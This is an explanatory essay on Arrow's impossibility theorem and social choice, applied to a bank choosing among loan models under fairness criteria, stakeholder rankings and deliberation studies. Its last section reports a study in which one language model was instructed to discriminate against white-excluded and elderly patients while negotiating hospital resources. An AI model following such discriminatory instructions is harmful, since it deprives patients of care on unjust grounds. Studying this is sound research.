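Independence compares two profiles over the same list of options. If the association changes its mind about P but still ranks A and T as before, independence requires the collective order of A and T to stay the same. It does not apply when the bank's lawyers withdraw P, because the list is then shorter, even though all the rankings of A and T are unchanged. Requiring that the removal of an option not change the order of the rest is a different condition, which is easy to confuse with independence.

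Arrow contributed to the confusion by motivating independence with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. The voters' preferences stay the same in this example, but his condition concerns what happens when preferences change. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken one condition for another, although others have defended him.

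Neither demand implies the other. Suppose the bank applies the Borda count once to the full list and then crosses out any model that the lawyers withdraw. Withdrawing a model then never changes the order of the others, but the rule violates independence because a stakeholder who moves P up or down changes the points that A and T receive. Now suppose the bank instead copies the officer's ranking when there are three models and the regulator's when there are two. Each procedure satisfies independence on its own list, but withdrawing P moves T from below A to above it.

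If the bank recounts the points after a withdrawal, the Borda count can also fail the second demand. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with four candidates in which the winner falls behind the runner-up once the two weakest drop out. They consider this especially awkward in decision support, where the list of options is rarely fixed in advance and depends largely on what the analysts chose to model. If a data science team added a fourth model to the bank's list, the order of the first three could change even though no one had changed their mind.

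### The case for and against independence

Arrow gave another argument for independence in the 1963 edition of his book. He thought collective judgments should rest on observable preferences, and nobody can observe preferences about options that are not available. This is a good reason to ignore what the stakeholders think of a model that the bank cannot build, but a poor reason to ignore what they think of P, which is available and appears in all three rankings. The political scientist Gerry Mackie similarly complains that, for the 2000 American presidential election, independence excludes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from the comparison of Bush and Gore, as if he were as irrelevant as Abraham Lincoln, although Nader was on the ballot.

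Some of the excluded information may indicate how much people care. The economist Eric Maskin argues that a voter who places several candidates between two others has probably expressed a stronger preference between those two than a voter who ranks them side by side. Gendler (2024) develops Maskin's proposal in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*. With only three models, a ranking is weak evidence of how strong a preference is. The regulator places P between T and A, but might still regard all three as nearly equal.

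In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2021) accept that A's lead over T should be measured only by the stakeholders' views of A and T. They object to independence mainly because they think the lead needed to rank one model above another should depend on the rest of the profile. In the original rankings, A leads T, T leads P and P leads A, each by two to one, so a rule that treats all stakeholders equally and all models equally has no reason to put any model above another. Once the regulator and the association prefer A to P, the cycle disappears, and the same two-to-one lead seems a good reason to put A above T. Independence prevents a rule from distinguishing these cases, which is why the three-way tie caused a problem.

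John Patty and Elizabeth Penn proved in 2014 that independence is also equivalent to a more attractive condition. If one person swaps two neighbouring options in her ranking, the collective order may change only for those two. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, reply that a single swap can create a cycle. If the officer ranks the models A, T, P, the regulator T, A, P and the association P, A, T, majority voting gives A, T, P. When the regulator swaps A and P, the original cycle appears, and A's majority over T is no longer enough to rank A above T.

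This objection seems right for the bank, which has complete rankings and no reason to discard most of what is in them. But without independence, opinions about P can affect the order of A and T, so a stakeholder can try to help her favourite by misreporting where she would put P.

### Wilson's theorem

A bank might prefer to give up unanimity, for example because the law rules out a result that all its stakeholders want. Yasusuke Murakami in 1968 and Robert Wilson in 1972 showed that this gains little. Holliday and Kelley state Murakami and Wilson's theorem with a much weaker condition in place of unanimity, which requires only that for any x and y, there is at least one profile for which the result puts x strictly above y. With three or more alternatives, unrestricted domain, collective ordering and independence, there must then be either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a person whose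 strict preferences the rule always reverses. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) recounts that Arrow's original version of the theorem did not assume unanimity either. It excluded the inverse dictator by requiring that additional support never harm an option.

Without even the weaker condition, the bank can sort the models into tiers whose order no stakeholder can change. Within a tier of three or more models, either the rule always ties them all or one stakeholder is a dictator or an inverse dictator over that tier. Stakeholders can decide the order within a tier of two by majority vote. For instance, the bank could always put P last and let the majority decide between A and T. This rule satisfies every condition except unanimity, since P would stay last even if all three stakeholders ranked it first.

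## Whether criteria count as voters

The rankings in Arrow's theorem need not come from different people. The loan officer alone could rank the three models by several criteria. Accuracy gives her original ranking, A, T, P, and the gap in approval rates among repayers gives the regulator's, T, P, A. Suppose she also wants clear explanations, and applicants find P's sample refusal letters the easiest to follow and T's the hardest, which gives P, A, T. If she prefers whichever model is better on more criteria, she prefers A to T, T to P and P to A, the same cycle that the three stakeholders produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May used this idea in 1954 to explain why people in experiments often had cyclical preferences.

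The proof of Arrow's theorem does not require the rankings to belong to people. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, restate the theorem with criteria in place of stakeholders. The same conditions apply, and no method for ranking three or more designs meets them all. Whether this result matters for the officer depends on whether the conditions are reasonable for criteria.

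### The dispute in engineering design

Engineers often choose between designs by scoring each one on each criterion in a matrix and adding up the weighted scores. In 1996 Hazelrigg argued that Arrow's theorem makes some popular design methods logically inconsistent. According to Jacobs and colleagues, his reason was that a group of customers has no collective satisfaction for a designer to maximise. Because this argument is about people, it supports applying the theorem to the bank's three stakeholders, but it does not show that one officer with three criteria has the same problem.

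Scott and Antonsson replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem has "only indirect application" to design. Engineers explicitly compare degrees of preference across criteria, such as when they decide how much extra cost a stronger part is worth, whereas social choice has no accepted way to make such comparisons between people. Franssen (2005) objected that the two problems have the same structure and that Arrow's conditions, properly interpreted, are reasonable for criteria too.

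Jacobs and colleagues think that much of this disagreement comes from unstated assumptions. They ask whether a method combines preferences or performances, how precisely it can measure them, and whether it can compare one scale with another. On an ordinal scale only the order means anything. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences do too, and on a ratio scale, such as kilograms, so do ratios. They summarise the known results roughly as follows:

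| | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales not comparable | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible, unless scores cannot be negative |
| Scales comparable | Possible | Possible | Possible |

More precise measurement is therefore not enough. The officer knows that A is two percentage points more accurate than T and that its gap among repayers is 20 points wider. Although both figures are in percentage points, she can't work out from them whether two points of accuracy matter more than 20 points of gap. For that she needs an exchange rate. If she decides that one point of accuracy is worth five points of gap, she can calculate an overall score for each model, and the ranking by score meets all the conditions. Scott and Antonsson are right that a common scale solves the problem, but this scale is a value judgement that she cannot read off the data. Rescaling every score to run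 from 0 to 1 only moves that judgement into the choice of scale.

The exception in the table does not avoid an exchange rate, because treating a 1% change as equally important on every criterion is also a choice of weights. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, points out that percentage changes are comparable even when the units are not, so one can ask whether the percentage gain on one criterion exceeds the percentage loss on another. For the bank, the answer depends on whether it reports accuracy or the error rate. Going from A to P raises the ratio between the two groups' approval rates among repayers from 0.78 to 0.88, a gain of 13%. Accuracy falls from 85% to 81%, a loss of 5%, which makes P seem better. But the error rate rises from 15% to 19%, an increase of 27%, which makes A seem better.

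Jacobs and colleagues think the criteria in a design problem are very rarely all comparable. A product that is too weak fails however much money it saves, and many people refuse to trade some moral values at all. Neither point seems decisive for the bank, which can first exclude the models that somebody finds unacceptable and then trade off criteria among the rest. A harder objection, which they make in a footnote, is that comparisons between people at least concern one kind of thing, such as welfare, while different criteria may reflect different values. But the officer is entitled to decide how much clarity is worth to her, while nobody has the same standing to decide how much her satisfaction counts against the regulator's.

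Methods that avoid such judgements can behave erratically. In an example from Jacobs and colleagues, a team scores three designs on yield, safety, controllability and revenue, with equal weights. On a scale from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent), the totals are 14, 13 and 11, so the first design wins. If the team instead gives three points to the best design on each criterion, two to the next and one to the worst, the totals are 8, 9 and 7, and the second design wins. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the change to a violation of independence, arguing that a five-point scale leaves room for two further designs. A better explanation, which they give in a footnote, is that the scores are at best ordinal, so adding them is meaningless.

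Another common method, Pugh's, marks each design as better than, worse than or the same as a reference design on each criterion. *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory* reports that in about one third of cases in a typical application, the selected design either changes with the arbitrary choice of reference or is wrong. Pugh warned engineers not to add up the marks.

### Criteria that cannot change their minds

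*Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem stretching to other fields* (Gaertner, 2018) surveys the engineering debate together with a similar one in the philosophy of science. Scientists judge theories by criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. Thomas Kuhn held that there are many reasonable ways to weigh these criteria and no neutral way to choose among them. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) treats each criterion as a voter and concludes instead that there is no acceptable way to combine the criteria if Arrow's conditions apply and scientists use only rankings.

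Non-dictatorship is the easiest condition to question here, because a criterion that always prevails wrongs nobody, while a person who does so may wrong everyone else. Okasha considers an empiricist who puts fit with the data first and uses simplicity only to break ties. This rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions. The bank could likewise put accuracy first, but models rarely tie exactly, so its fairness criteria would hardly ever matter. Okasha objects to the empiricist's rule because data contain noise, and the theory that fits them best may have fitted the noise too. A model chosen only for its accuracy on past loans can have the same problem.

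A more fundamental objection concerns unrestricted domain. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that a moral criterion, unlike a person, cannot change its mind about a given set of options. Morreau (2013) applied this idea to scientific theories in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. No experiment will change which of two theories is simpler. Only their order by fit can change, because the data could have been different. With seven theories and two criteria, there are over two billion profiles if every ranking is possible, but at most 511 can occur in Morreau's simple model of science. A method for choosing theories doesn't need to handle the rest, so Arrow's theorem, as originally stated, does not apply.

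Most of the bank's criteria resemble fit more than simplicity. On one set of test data, accuracy and the fairness metrics each give a single ranking of A, P and T. But A makes only four more correct decisions than T among 200 applicants, and next year's applicants could easily reverse that. A bank that plans to reuse its method must prepare for many profiles, although perhaps not for all 2,197. Even a bank that chooses only once has a reason to consider several profiles, which is to check whether small errors in the input would change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions this kind of check, called sensitivity analysis.

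In his 2015 reply, Okasha accepts that some criteria give the same ranking in every profile but denies that this removes the problem. Impossibility theorems also hold for many smaller sets of profiles, and Morreau had not shown that the set in science is small enough to avoid them. Okasha knew of no general answer for two criteria when one is fixed, but the economist John Weymark had given him a partial one for rankings without ties. In that case a rule can meet the remaining conditions, but every set of three options contains at least one pair whose order a single criterion always determines.

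A fixed criterion can make an aggregation rule possible without making it one that a bank should adopt. Suppose the order by simplicity is always A, T, P, while the order by accuracy can vary freely. The bank always ranks A first and uses accuracy to order T and P. This rule satisfies unanimity, because T and P are never simpler than A. It also satisfies independence, and neither criterion prevails on every pair. But the bank would rank A first even if new data showed it to be the least accurate model by 30 points.

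### When one profile is enough

Some versions of the theorem need only one profile. Economists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s in response to Paul Samuelson, who thought that Arrow's use of changing preferences was irrelevant to judging what is best for a society with the preferences it has. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives a short proof for two people, which also works for two criteria.

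With only one profile, independence has no effect, and neutrality takes its place. Neutrality means that if the individual rankings of x and y follow the same pattern as those of w and z, the collective ranking must order both pairs the same way. The theorem also assumes that the profile is diverse enough to include three options x, y and z such that everyone prefers x to y, but opinions differ over x and z and over y and z.

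The bank's figures for accuracy and for the gap among repayers have exactly this pattern. T is better than P on both criteria. A is more accurate than either T or P but has a larger gap than both. By unanimity, T must be above P. There are then three possibilities for A and T:

- If A ties with T, neutrality requires A to tie with P as well, since accuracy favours A and the gap counts against it in both comparisons. Then T and P would also have to tie, which contradicts unanimity.
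- If A is above T, neutrality puts A above P. The result is A, T, P, the ranking by accuracy.
- If T is above A, neutrality puts P above A. The result is T, P, A, the ranking by the gap.

So the overall ranking must copy one of the two criteria, and the single-profile theorem counts that criterion as a dictator. But a match in one profile can be harmless, as it was for the officer in the earlier example, and putting T first is a sensible compromise for a bank that cares about both criteria. The result is still restrictive because it excludes the ranking T, A, P. The officer might prefer that ranking if she would give up two points of accuracy to close a gap of 20, but not four points to reduce it by ten.

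Neutrality is the reason for this restriction, and Samuelson attacked it. He imagined two people who share 100 chocolates. Most observers would approve of taking one chocolate from a person who has all 100 and giving it to the other. But under neutrality only the direction of each person's preference counts, so the same judgement would require giving the second person all 100. Feldman and Serrano answer that majority voting is also neutral, as is any other procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength. This is a fair defence of neutrality in elections, where ballots don't show how much people care, but a weak one for criteria, because the bank knows that the differences in accuracy are two and four points and has no reason to treat them alike.

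With more than two people or criteria, these assumptions are not enough. Feldman and Serrano give an example with three people and four options in which majority voting satisfies them all. Their general theorem requires more diversity and a stronger form of neutrality: if x has enough support to be ranked above y, the same ranking must hold for any other pair with at least as much support and no more opposition. Morreau proves a related result for theory choice, in which variety among the options makes up for a lack of variety among the profiles. He leaves open whether real science has enough of that variety.

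### Weighing criteria, then combining people

A real system usually has both problems. Each stakeholder first weighs the criteria to arrive at a ranking, and the bank then has to combine the stakeholders' rankings.

Suppose the officer starts with a model's accuracy in percentage points and deducts 0.05 for each point of the gap among repayers. The regulator uses the same two criteria but deducts a full point for each point of the gap. The association gives a model two points for every loan, adds one for every loan to a person who would repay, and deducts 0.05 for each point of the gap in overall approval rates. Their scores are:

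| | Officer | Regulator | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 65 | 268.5 |
| Model T | 83 | 83 | 267.5 |
| Model P | 80.5 | 71 | 271 |

Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle at the first stage. Each stakeholder has an exchange rate between criteria, so each formula always gives a ranking, and the order of A and T never depends on P. At the second stage, the scores rank the models in the same three orders as before, which produce the majority cycle. The theorem applies here if the bank uses only the rankings. The bank cannot simply add the scores in the table, because a point in the officer's formula has no known equivalent in the association's.

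McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017), in *Impossible by design?*, draw the same boundary for engineering teams. In their view, Arrow's theorem applies early in a project, while the members still disagree about which criteria matter, how to measure them and how much weight each deserves. Once they agree on these, the team has one multi-criteria problem and the theorem no longer applies. This is right once the members agree, but they still have to reach that agreement. If they propose three or more sets of weights and rank them, any rule for combining those rankings is again subject to Arrow's theorem.

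Agreeing on weights may also be little easier than agreeing on a model. In the case of only the officer and the regulator, the disagreement is over how much to deduct for each point of the gap. With a deduction below 0.1, the ranking is A, T, P. Between 0.1 and 0.4 it is T, A, P, and above 0.4 it is T, P, A. Anyone who has seen the models' results can therefore work out which weight favours which model, and argue for the weight that favours the model they prefer. The bank could reduce this problem by settling the weights before anyone sees the results.

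Averaging the two opinions doesn't settle it either. The average of 0.05 and 1 is 0.525, which gives the regulator's ranking. But the two could just as well state how many points of gap they would accept for one point of accuracy. The officer's answer is then 20 and the regulator's is 1. The average is 10.5, which corresponds to a deduction of about 0.095 and gives the officer's ranking. The bank would have to choose between these two averages of the same opinions.

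### Weights without people

Some researchers try to avoid the disagreement by calculating the weights from the data. Minatel, dos Santos and colleagues do this in *AHP–Gaussian To Enhance Model Selection Based On Multiple Fairness Criteria* to choose a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Their five measures are predictive performance and four ratios between two groups, one each for predictive performance, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds (equal true-positive and false-positive rates). The weight of each measure is its standard deviation among the candidate models divided by its mean, so measures on which the candidates differ more count for more. The researchers present the absence of human weighting as an advantage.

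They tested the method on ten datasets with seven learning algorithms, choosing each time among 32 settings. It improved the average of each of the five measures by 0.15 to 0.83 percentage points compared with adding the measures up, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The method also violates independence. Suppose model X scores 0.80 on one measure and 0.70 on another, while model Y scores 0.70 and 0.80. If a third model scores 0.75 and 0.30, the second measure varies much more than the first and gets over six times its weight, so Y wins. If the third model scores 0.30 and 0.75 instead, X wins. The scores of X and Y are the same in both cases, and the third model comes last in both. A data science team could therefore decide between two good models by adding a suitable bad one to the list.

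The calculation still depends on human judgement. People chose the five measures, two of which reward equal true-positive rates, and decided that variation should determine importance. If the bank scored A, P and T on accuracy, the ratio of approval rates and the same ratio among repayers, the formula would give accuracy about 5% of the total weight, because the three models differ so little in it. The ratio of approval rates would get 68%, and P would win. The association would welcome this result, but the officer would probably ask who had decided that accuracy should count for so little.

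## When stakeholders' preferences share a structure

One way around Arrow's theorem is to give up unrestricted domain and ask only for a rule that works for the profiles that are likely to occur. This helps if the stakeholders' preferences have something in common. Their favourites can differ, as long as they all see the options as lying on the same line, for example from strict to lenient, and each likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked because a graph of how much someone likes each option rises to one peak and falls away on both sides.

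### The median favourite

Suppose the bank has five models that differ in the gap between the two groups' approval rates: 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 points. Closing the gap costs some accuracy. The association wants no gap, the regulator thinks 6 points a reasonable balance, and the officer wants the most accurate model, which has a gap of 12. If their preferences are single-peaked, the officer ranks the models 12, 9, 6, 3, 0 and the association ranks them in the opposite order. The regulator puts 6 first and may put either 3 or 9 second. The 6-point model beats each of the others by two votes to one:

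| Comparison | For the 6-point model | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 0 | Regulator, officer | Association |
| 6 or 3 | Regulator, officer | Association |
| 6 or 9 | Regulator, association | Officer |
| 6 or 12 | Regulator, association | Officer |

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the same happens with any number of options and any odd number of people. If the people line up in order of their favourites, the middle person's favourite is the median. The middle person and everyone further right in the line prefer the median to any option on its left, because moving left from the median takes them further from what they want. Together they are more than half, so the median beats any option on its left. The same argument applies to options on its right.

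The remaining options can't form a cycle either. If the bank removes the 6-point model, preferences over the other four are still single-peaked, so one of them beats the other three. Repeating this step ranks all five.

With an odd number of stakeholders and no ties in their rankings, majority voting therefore satisfies collective ordering, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, and gives up only unrestricted domain. In this profile the collective ranking matches the regulator's, because the officer and the association disagree about every pair and the regulator's vote decides each one. But if the officer came to prefer a gap of 3 points, the 3-point model would win.

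With an even number of stakeholders, majority voting can fail to produce a ranking even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose one stakeholder ranks three models, with gaps of 0, 3 and 6 points, in the order 0, 3, 6, and a second ranks them 3, 6, 0. The 0-point model ties with each of the others, so a ranking would have to place 3 and 6 level, but both stakeholders prefer 3 to 6. A bank with an even number of stakeholders could make the number odd by adding a fixed single-peaked ballot of its own, such as one that always prefers the smaller gap.

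Only 16 of the 120 ways to rank five models without ties are single-peaked on a given line. One stakeholder with any of the other 104 rankings removes the guarantee, though this doesn't necessarily produce a cycle. With three people and three models, the rankings fit some line in 168 of the 216 possible profiles, and majority voting still produces a ranking in 36 of the other 48.

The bank also has to decide what to do when the rankings don't fit any line. It could add a fallback to the procedure, such as counting points. But the combined procedure would then cover every profile, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate one of the other conditions.

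### Why exaggeration does not help

Under the median rule, each stakeholder names a favourite and the bank adopts the median, here a gap of 6 points. The officer would like a larger gap, but naming any favourite above 6 leaves the median unchanged. If she names 3, the median becomes 3, which she likes even less. The association faces the same problem in the other direction, and the regulator already has its favourite, so none of them gains by lying.

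With an average, a stakeholder can gain by misreporting her preference. If the officer's true favourite is 9, the average of 0, 6 and 9 is 5, but she can raise it to 6 by claiming to want 12. The median is 6 in both cases. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, credit the general result to a 1980 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin and count it as a second advantage of single-peaked preferences, alongside the absence of cycles.

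The protection depends on the preferences being single-peaked. An officer might like the 12-point model best but prefer no gap to a compromise, perhaps because a gap of zero is easy to defend in public. If she names 0 as her favourite, she moves the median from 6 to 0 and gets her second choice.

The median is also not always a compromise. If two of the three stakeholders want a gap of zero, the bank adopts zero however strongly the third objects. The result also depends on who gets a vote. If the bank invites two more of its own departments and both want 12 points, the median of the five favourites is 12.

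### Two dimensions

The preferences behind the loan cycle in the original example are not single-peaked, whatever order the models A, P and T are placed in along a line. Someone with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three models last, because they like the far end least if their favourite is at one end, and one of the two ends least if their favourite is in the middle. But the officer ranks P last, the regulator ranks A last and the association ranks T last, so none of the three models can go in the middle.

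The obvious way to order the models on a line is by their gap in approval rates, which is 30 points for A, 10 for T and zero for P. The officer's ranking (A, T, P) and the regulator's (T, P, A) fit this order. The association's ranking (P, A, T) does not, because it puts both ends above the middle. The association prefers A to T because A approves two more applicants who would repay. If it considered only the gap, it would rank the models P, T, A. Nobody would then rank T last, and T would beat both of the others.

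The association's second concern illustrates a general problem. When people care about two things, their preferences can be perfectly regular and still produce a cycle. Suppose three models differ in their approval gap and in the percentage of applications that they pass to a human reviewer. Each of three stakeholders has a favourite combination and judges a model by its total distance from that combination, adding the difference in the gap to the difference in reviews:

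| | Gap 0, reviews 0 | Gap 12, reviews 0 | Gap 6, reviews 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants gap 4, reviews 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Wants gap 10, reviews 4 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Wants gap 4, reviews 7 | 11 | 15 | 5 |

Lower numbers are better. Two of the three people prefer the first model to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Yet each person has one ideal gap and one ideal rate of review, and likes a model less the further it is from either ideal.

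The bank could hold a separate vote on each feature. The median gap is 4 points and the median rate of review is 4%, but none of the three models combines the two, and the bank may not be able to build one that does. Separate votes also make less sense when the features interact. For instance, a stakeholder might accept a wide gap only if people reviewed the refusals.

### Preferences over fairness metrics

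Few surveys have examined whether real stakeholders share a line. The largest is Yokota and Nakao's December 2022 survey of 837 American crowdworkers. The scenario was a job-matching website whose software predicts which candidates an employer will hire. Each question listed ten applicants with their race (black or white), their expertise (high or low), whether they got the job, and the predictions of two hypothetical models. The predictions differed for only two of the ten applicants. Each participant answered twenty questions, choosing the model they thought was better each time.

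The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to seven metrics. They assumed that a model's value to a person is a weighted sum of its metrics, and that the person is more likely to choose the model with the higher sum. They looked for the weights that made the person's twenty choices most probable, then grouped people with similar weights into five clusters.

Two clusters contained 745 people, or 89%. The 377 people in one gave high priority to specificity (the share of unsuccessful candidates whom the model correctly predicts will not be hired) and low priority to precision (the share of predicted hires who were hired). The 368 in the other did the reverse. (A later passage of the paper swaps the two.) Neither cluster had a marked view on the fairness metrics. The remaining 92 people did, but they disagreed. A cluster of 41 favoured equal opportunity and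 gave little weight to equal selection rates, another of 22 did the opposite, and a third of 29 gave low priority to equal opportunity without a clear view on selection rates.

Specificity and precision both improve when a model makes fewer false predictions of success, so they tend to rise and fall together, even though the clusters at first seem to place them at opposite ends of a line. With this overlap, twenty choices are not many for estimating seven weights, and a few answers may be enough to shift the weight from one metric to the other. Some people with similar tastes may therefore have ended up in opposite clusters. Yokota and Nakao acknowledge the same difficulty with two other metrics. They could not tell whether participants cared about sensitivity (the true-positive rate) or about equal opportunity, which compares that rate between groups.

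The finding that most people had no view on fairness also calls for caution. The study measured group fairness by ratios, such as the selection rate of black applicants divided by that of white applicants. A ratio of one means perfect equality, so someone who wants equality has single-peaked preferences with the peak at one. A weighted sum can represent a preference for ever higher or ever lower ratios, but not a peak in between. A participant who consistently chose the more equal model could therefore get a weight near zero and look indifferent.

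The participants were also unusual in that 94.8% said they had helped develop at least one machine learning model, all had jobs, and 89% were white. Yokota and Nakao warn that people without experience developing models may show less clear patterns. They also compared participants' backgrounds across clusters and found, for example, that non-white participants were overrepresented in two of the small clusters. Those clusters contained six and four non-white people, too few to support a conclusion.

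If the figures are roughly right, the median weight on every fairness metric would be close to zero, and the 92 people who cared would have almost no effect on the result under the median rule. Yokota and Nakao criticize averaging for disregarding minorities in this way, but a median can disregard them even more completely.

Luo and colleagues studied far fewer people, 18 potential borrowers, but asked them about the metrics directly. Their procedure is called EARN, for "explain, ask, review, negotiate". Before the teams met, software showed participants each metric's results in charts and individual cases, and they chose their top three metrics and set thresholds for an acceptable model. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency. The last two counts both include two people who ranked those metrics equal first. Nobody put demographic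 parity first, although it is among the metrics researchers use most.

If metrics that someone left out of their published list count as lower than those on it, conditional statistical parity beats each of the other seven metrics by majority. Its closest win is against counterfactual fairness, by 11 votes to 6. It also beats every other metric within the second team, so that team deadlocked because it insisted on unanimity, not because its majority preferences formed a cycle.

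With conditional statistical parity in the middle and the two individual metrics at the ends, 14 of the 18 people have single-peaked preferences over the three most popular metrics. Much of this fit is guaranteed, because with three options and no ties, at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the people. Placing that option in the middle makes at least two-thirds of the rankings single-peaked. The line is also hard to interpret, since it runs from one kind of individual fairness through a group metric to another kind.

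Thresholds are a better candidate for the median rule, because they are numbers and so have an order. The largest gaps between groups that the 18 people would tolerate ranged from 0% to 30%. The average was 9.3% and the median was 9%, halfway between the two middle answers of 8% and 10%. If the person who answered 30% had said 100%, the average would have risen to 13% and the median would have stayed the same. Luo and colleagues asked only for each person's preferred threshold, so it is an assumption, though a plausible one, that someone who wants 5% would prefer 10% to 20%. A bank could therefore choose the metric another way and use the median for the threshold.

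Even then, one metric may not be enough. In a later study, Luo and colleagues asked people without expertise in AI to choose which features of an applicant a credit model should treat fairly, and then to choose a metric for each. The 26 people in the analysis picked six features on average, including some that the law does not protect, such as whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty of them used different metrics for different features, so each feature adds at least one dimension to their preferences. One person used four metrics for four features: consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender, and a self-written definition for the purpose of the loan. Tolerance also varied, from an average of about 3% for some common pairings of a feature and a metric to as much as 40% for one person's own definition.

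### Whether discussion creates a line

If stakeholders do not at first order the options along the same line, discussion might lead them to do so. List and colleagues use the term meta-agreement for agreement on what the question is about, as distinct from agreement on the answer. They describe three steps towards it, using energy policy as an example. People first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn where the options lie on that trade-off. Coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner and costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the others by their distance from it. People who complete all three steps can still disagree about whether to burn coal.

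List and colleagues tested the idea on deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the same survey again. The data covered 13 issues from nine polls, including electricity supply in Texas, the Australian referendum on becoming a republic, and an airport in Connecticut. List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line.

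This share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by an average of 13 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention and by about zero on the three best-known issues. The best-known issues had started at 75%, but they had only three options each, which makes a high share easier to reach. The pattern was the same after a rough correction for the number of options. The share also rose more among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend (15 points) than among those who knew less (5 points), which suggests that people were learning about the issue and not just copying a party line.

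Discussion did not bring people closer to agreeing on an answer. The chance that two random participants had the same favourite fell by almost five percentage points on average, and rose on only four of the 13 issues. But the option that would win a majority vote changed on eight of the 13 issues. A bank should therefore expect discussion to affect which model wins, even if it does little to reduce disagreement.

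For the seven least-known issues, which had four options each, the average share rose from 49% to 63%, well short of the 100% that Black's theorem requires. The increase still helps in a large group, because cycles become less likely as the share rises. List and colleagues confirmed this with a million random profiles for groups of various sizes. With three stakeholders and three models, the gain can't be gradual, because either all three rankings fit a line or only two do. Which of these holds in the loan example depends on whether the association changes its ranking.

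There are reasons to doubt that it would. A regulator and an association of applicants have usually thought about fair lending for years, so their case is closer to the well-known issues, on which a weekend of discussion made no difference. They also speak for organisations and may not be free to adopt a new view. More fundamentally, the association would have to stop caring how many loans go to people who would repay, so the discussion would produce a ranking by leaving out a reasonable concern.

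Discussion can even make group preferences less coherent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revise their rankings after hearing those of others. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create cycles and other incoherent group preferences rather than remove them, whether or not the members reached meta-agreement. The simulation does not show how often real committees behave this way, but people in many stakeholder meetings are strongly attached to their own opinions.

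Rafiee Rad and Roy also point out that people are often indifferent between options. In that case, a coherent result is secured by single-plateaued rather than single-peaked preferences, meaning that several neighbouring options can share the top place. In their simulations, deliberation without strong bias tended to bring groups closer to this condition. But in their view, agreement on a dimension does not explain this tendency, although it is supposed to explain the one towards single-peaked preferences.

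In Luo and colleagues' EARN study, three teams discussed fairness metrics, and all three ended by combining metrics. The study recorded what the teams agreed on but did not collect new individual rankings, so it can't show whether discussion brought the members' preferences closer to fitting along a single line. The result suggests that negotiators look for a way to avoid choosing. They can do that when drawing up a list of standards, which can grow, but not when choosing among three finished models.

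Some change would also happen without discussion. In Luo and colleagues' later study, each person worked alone with a researcher who offered no opinions, yet 10 of the 26 changed the order of their priorities after matching features with metrics. Most of them moved a single feature near the top of the list. In a before-and-after comparison of a stakeholder meeting, such changes would look like effects of the meeting. List and colleagues had some protection against this mistake, because in one poll half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax revenue first. The results suggested that the discussions caused most of the improvement.

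### A negotiation between language models

A bank or hospital might also leave the discussion to software. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language models negotiate how to allocate scarce hospital resources. Each case had eight patients and fixed supplies, such as three intensive-care beds, two ventilators and 80 hours of nursing a week. The guided model received passages from a philosophical work such as John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. Its opponent had either no ethical guidance or instructions to discriminate, for instance in favour of white patients and against the elderly. Over three rounds, each model proposed an allocation, justified it and criticised the other's. They held 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six philosophies and two kinds of opponent. The models were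 Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024.

The main score was the share of a patient's needs for which the patient received anything, so a single hour of nursing counted as meeting the need for nursing. When the guided model had read Rawls, its final plan met an average of 67% of the worst-served patient's needs against the neutral opponent and 59% against the discriminating one. The discriminating model's own final plan met 6%, but 50% when its opponent had instead read Derek Parfit, who argues that benefits matter more the worse off a person is. The discriminating model's instructions were the same in both cases, so the arguments it faced probably made a difference.

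Chaki and colleagues draw the larger conclusion that fairness emerges from the negotiation, so that the joint final allocation can meet standards neither model would have reached alone. Their figures do not establish this, because they score each model's final plan separately and include neither a score for a joint plan nor average first-round scores for comparison. In the one debate that the paper prints in full, which Chaki and colleagues call a negative example, the result got worse. The guided model's first plan met at least 50% of every patient's needs, but its last plan met only 25% for the worst-served patient. The two models' final plans also allocated 50 and 53 units of one drug, when the hospital had only 45.

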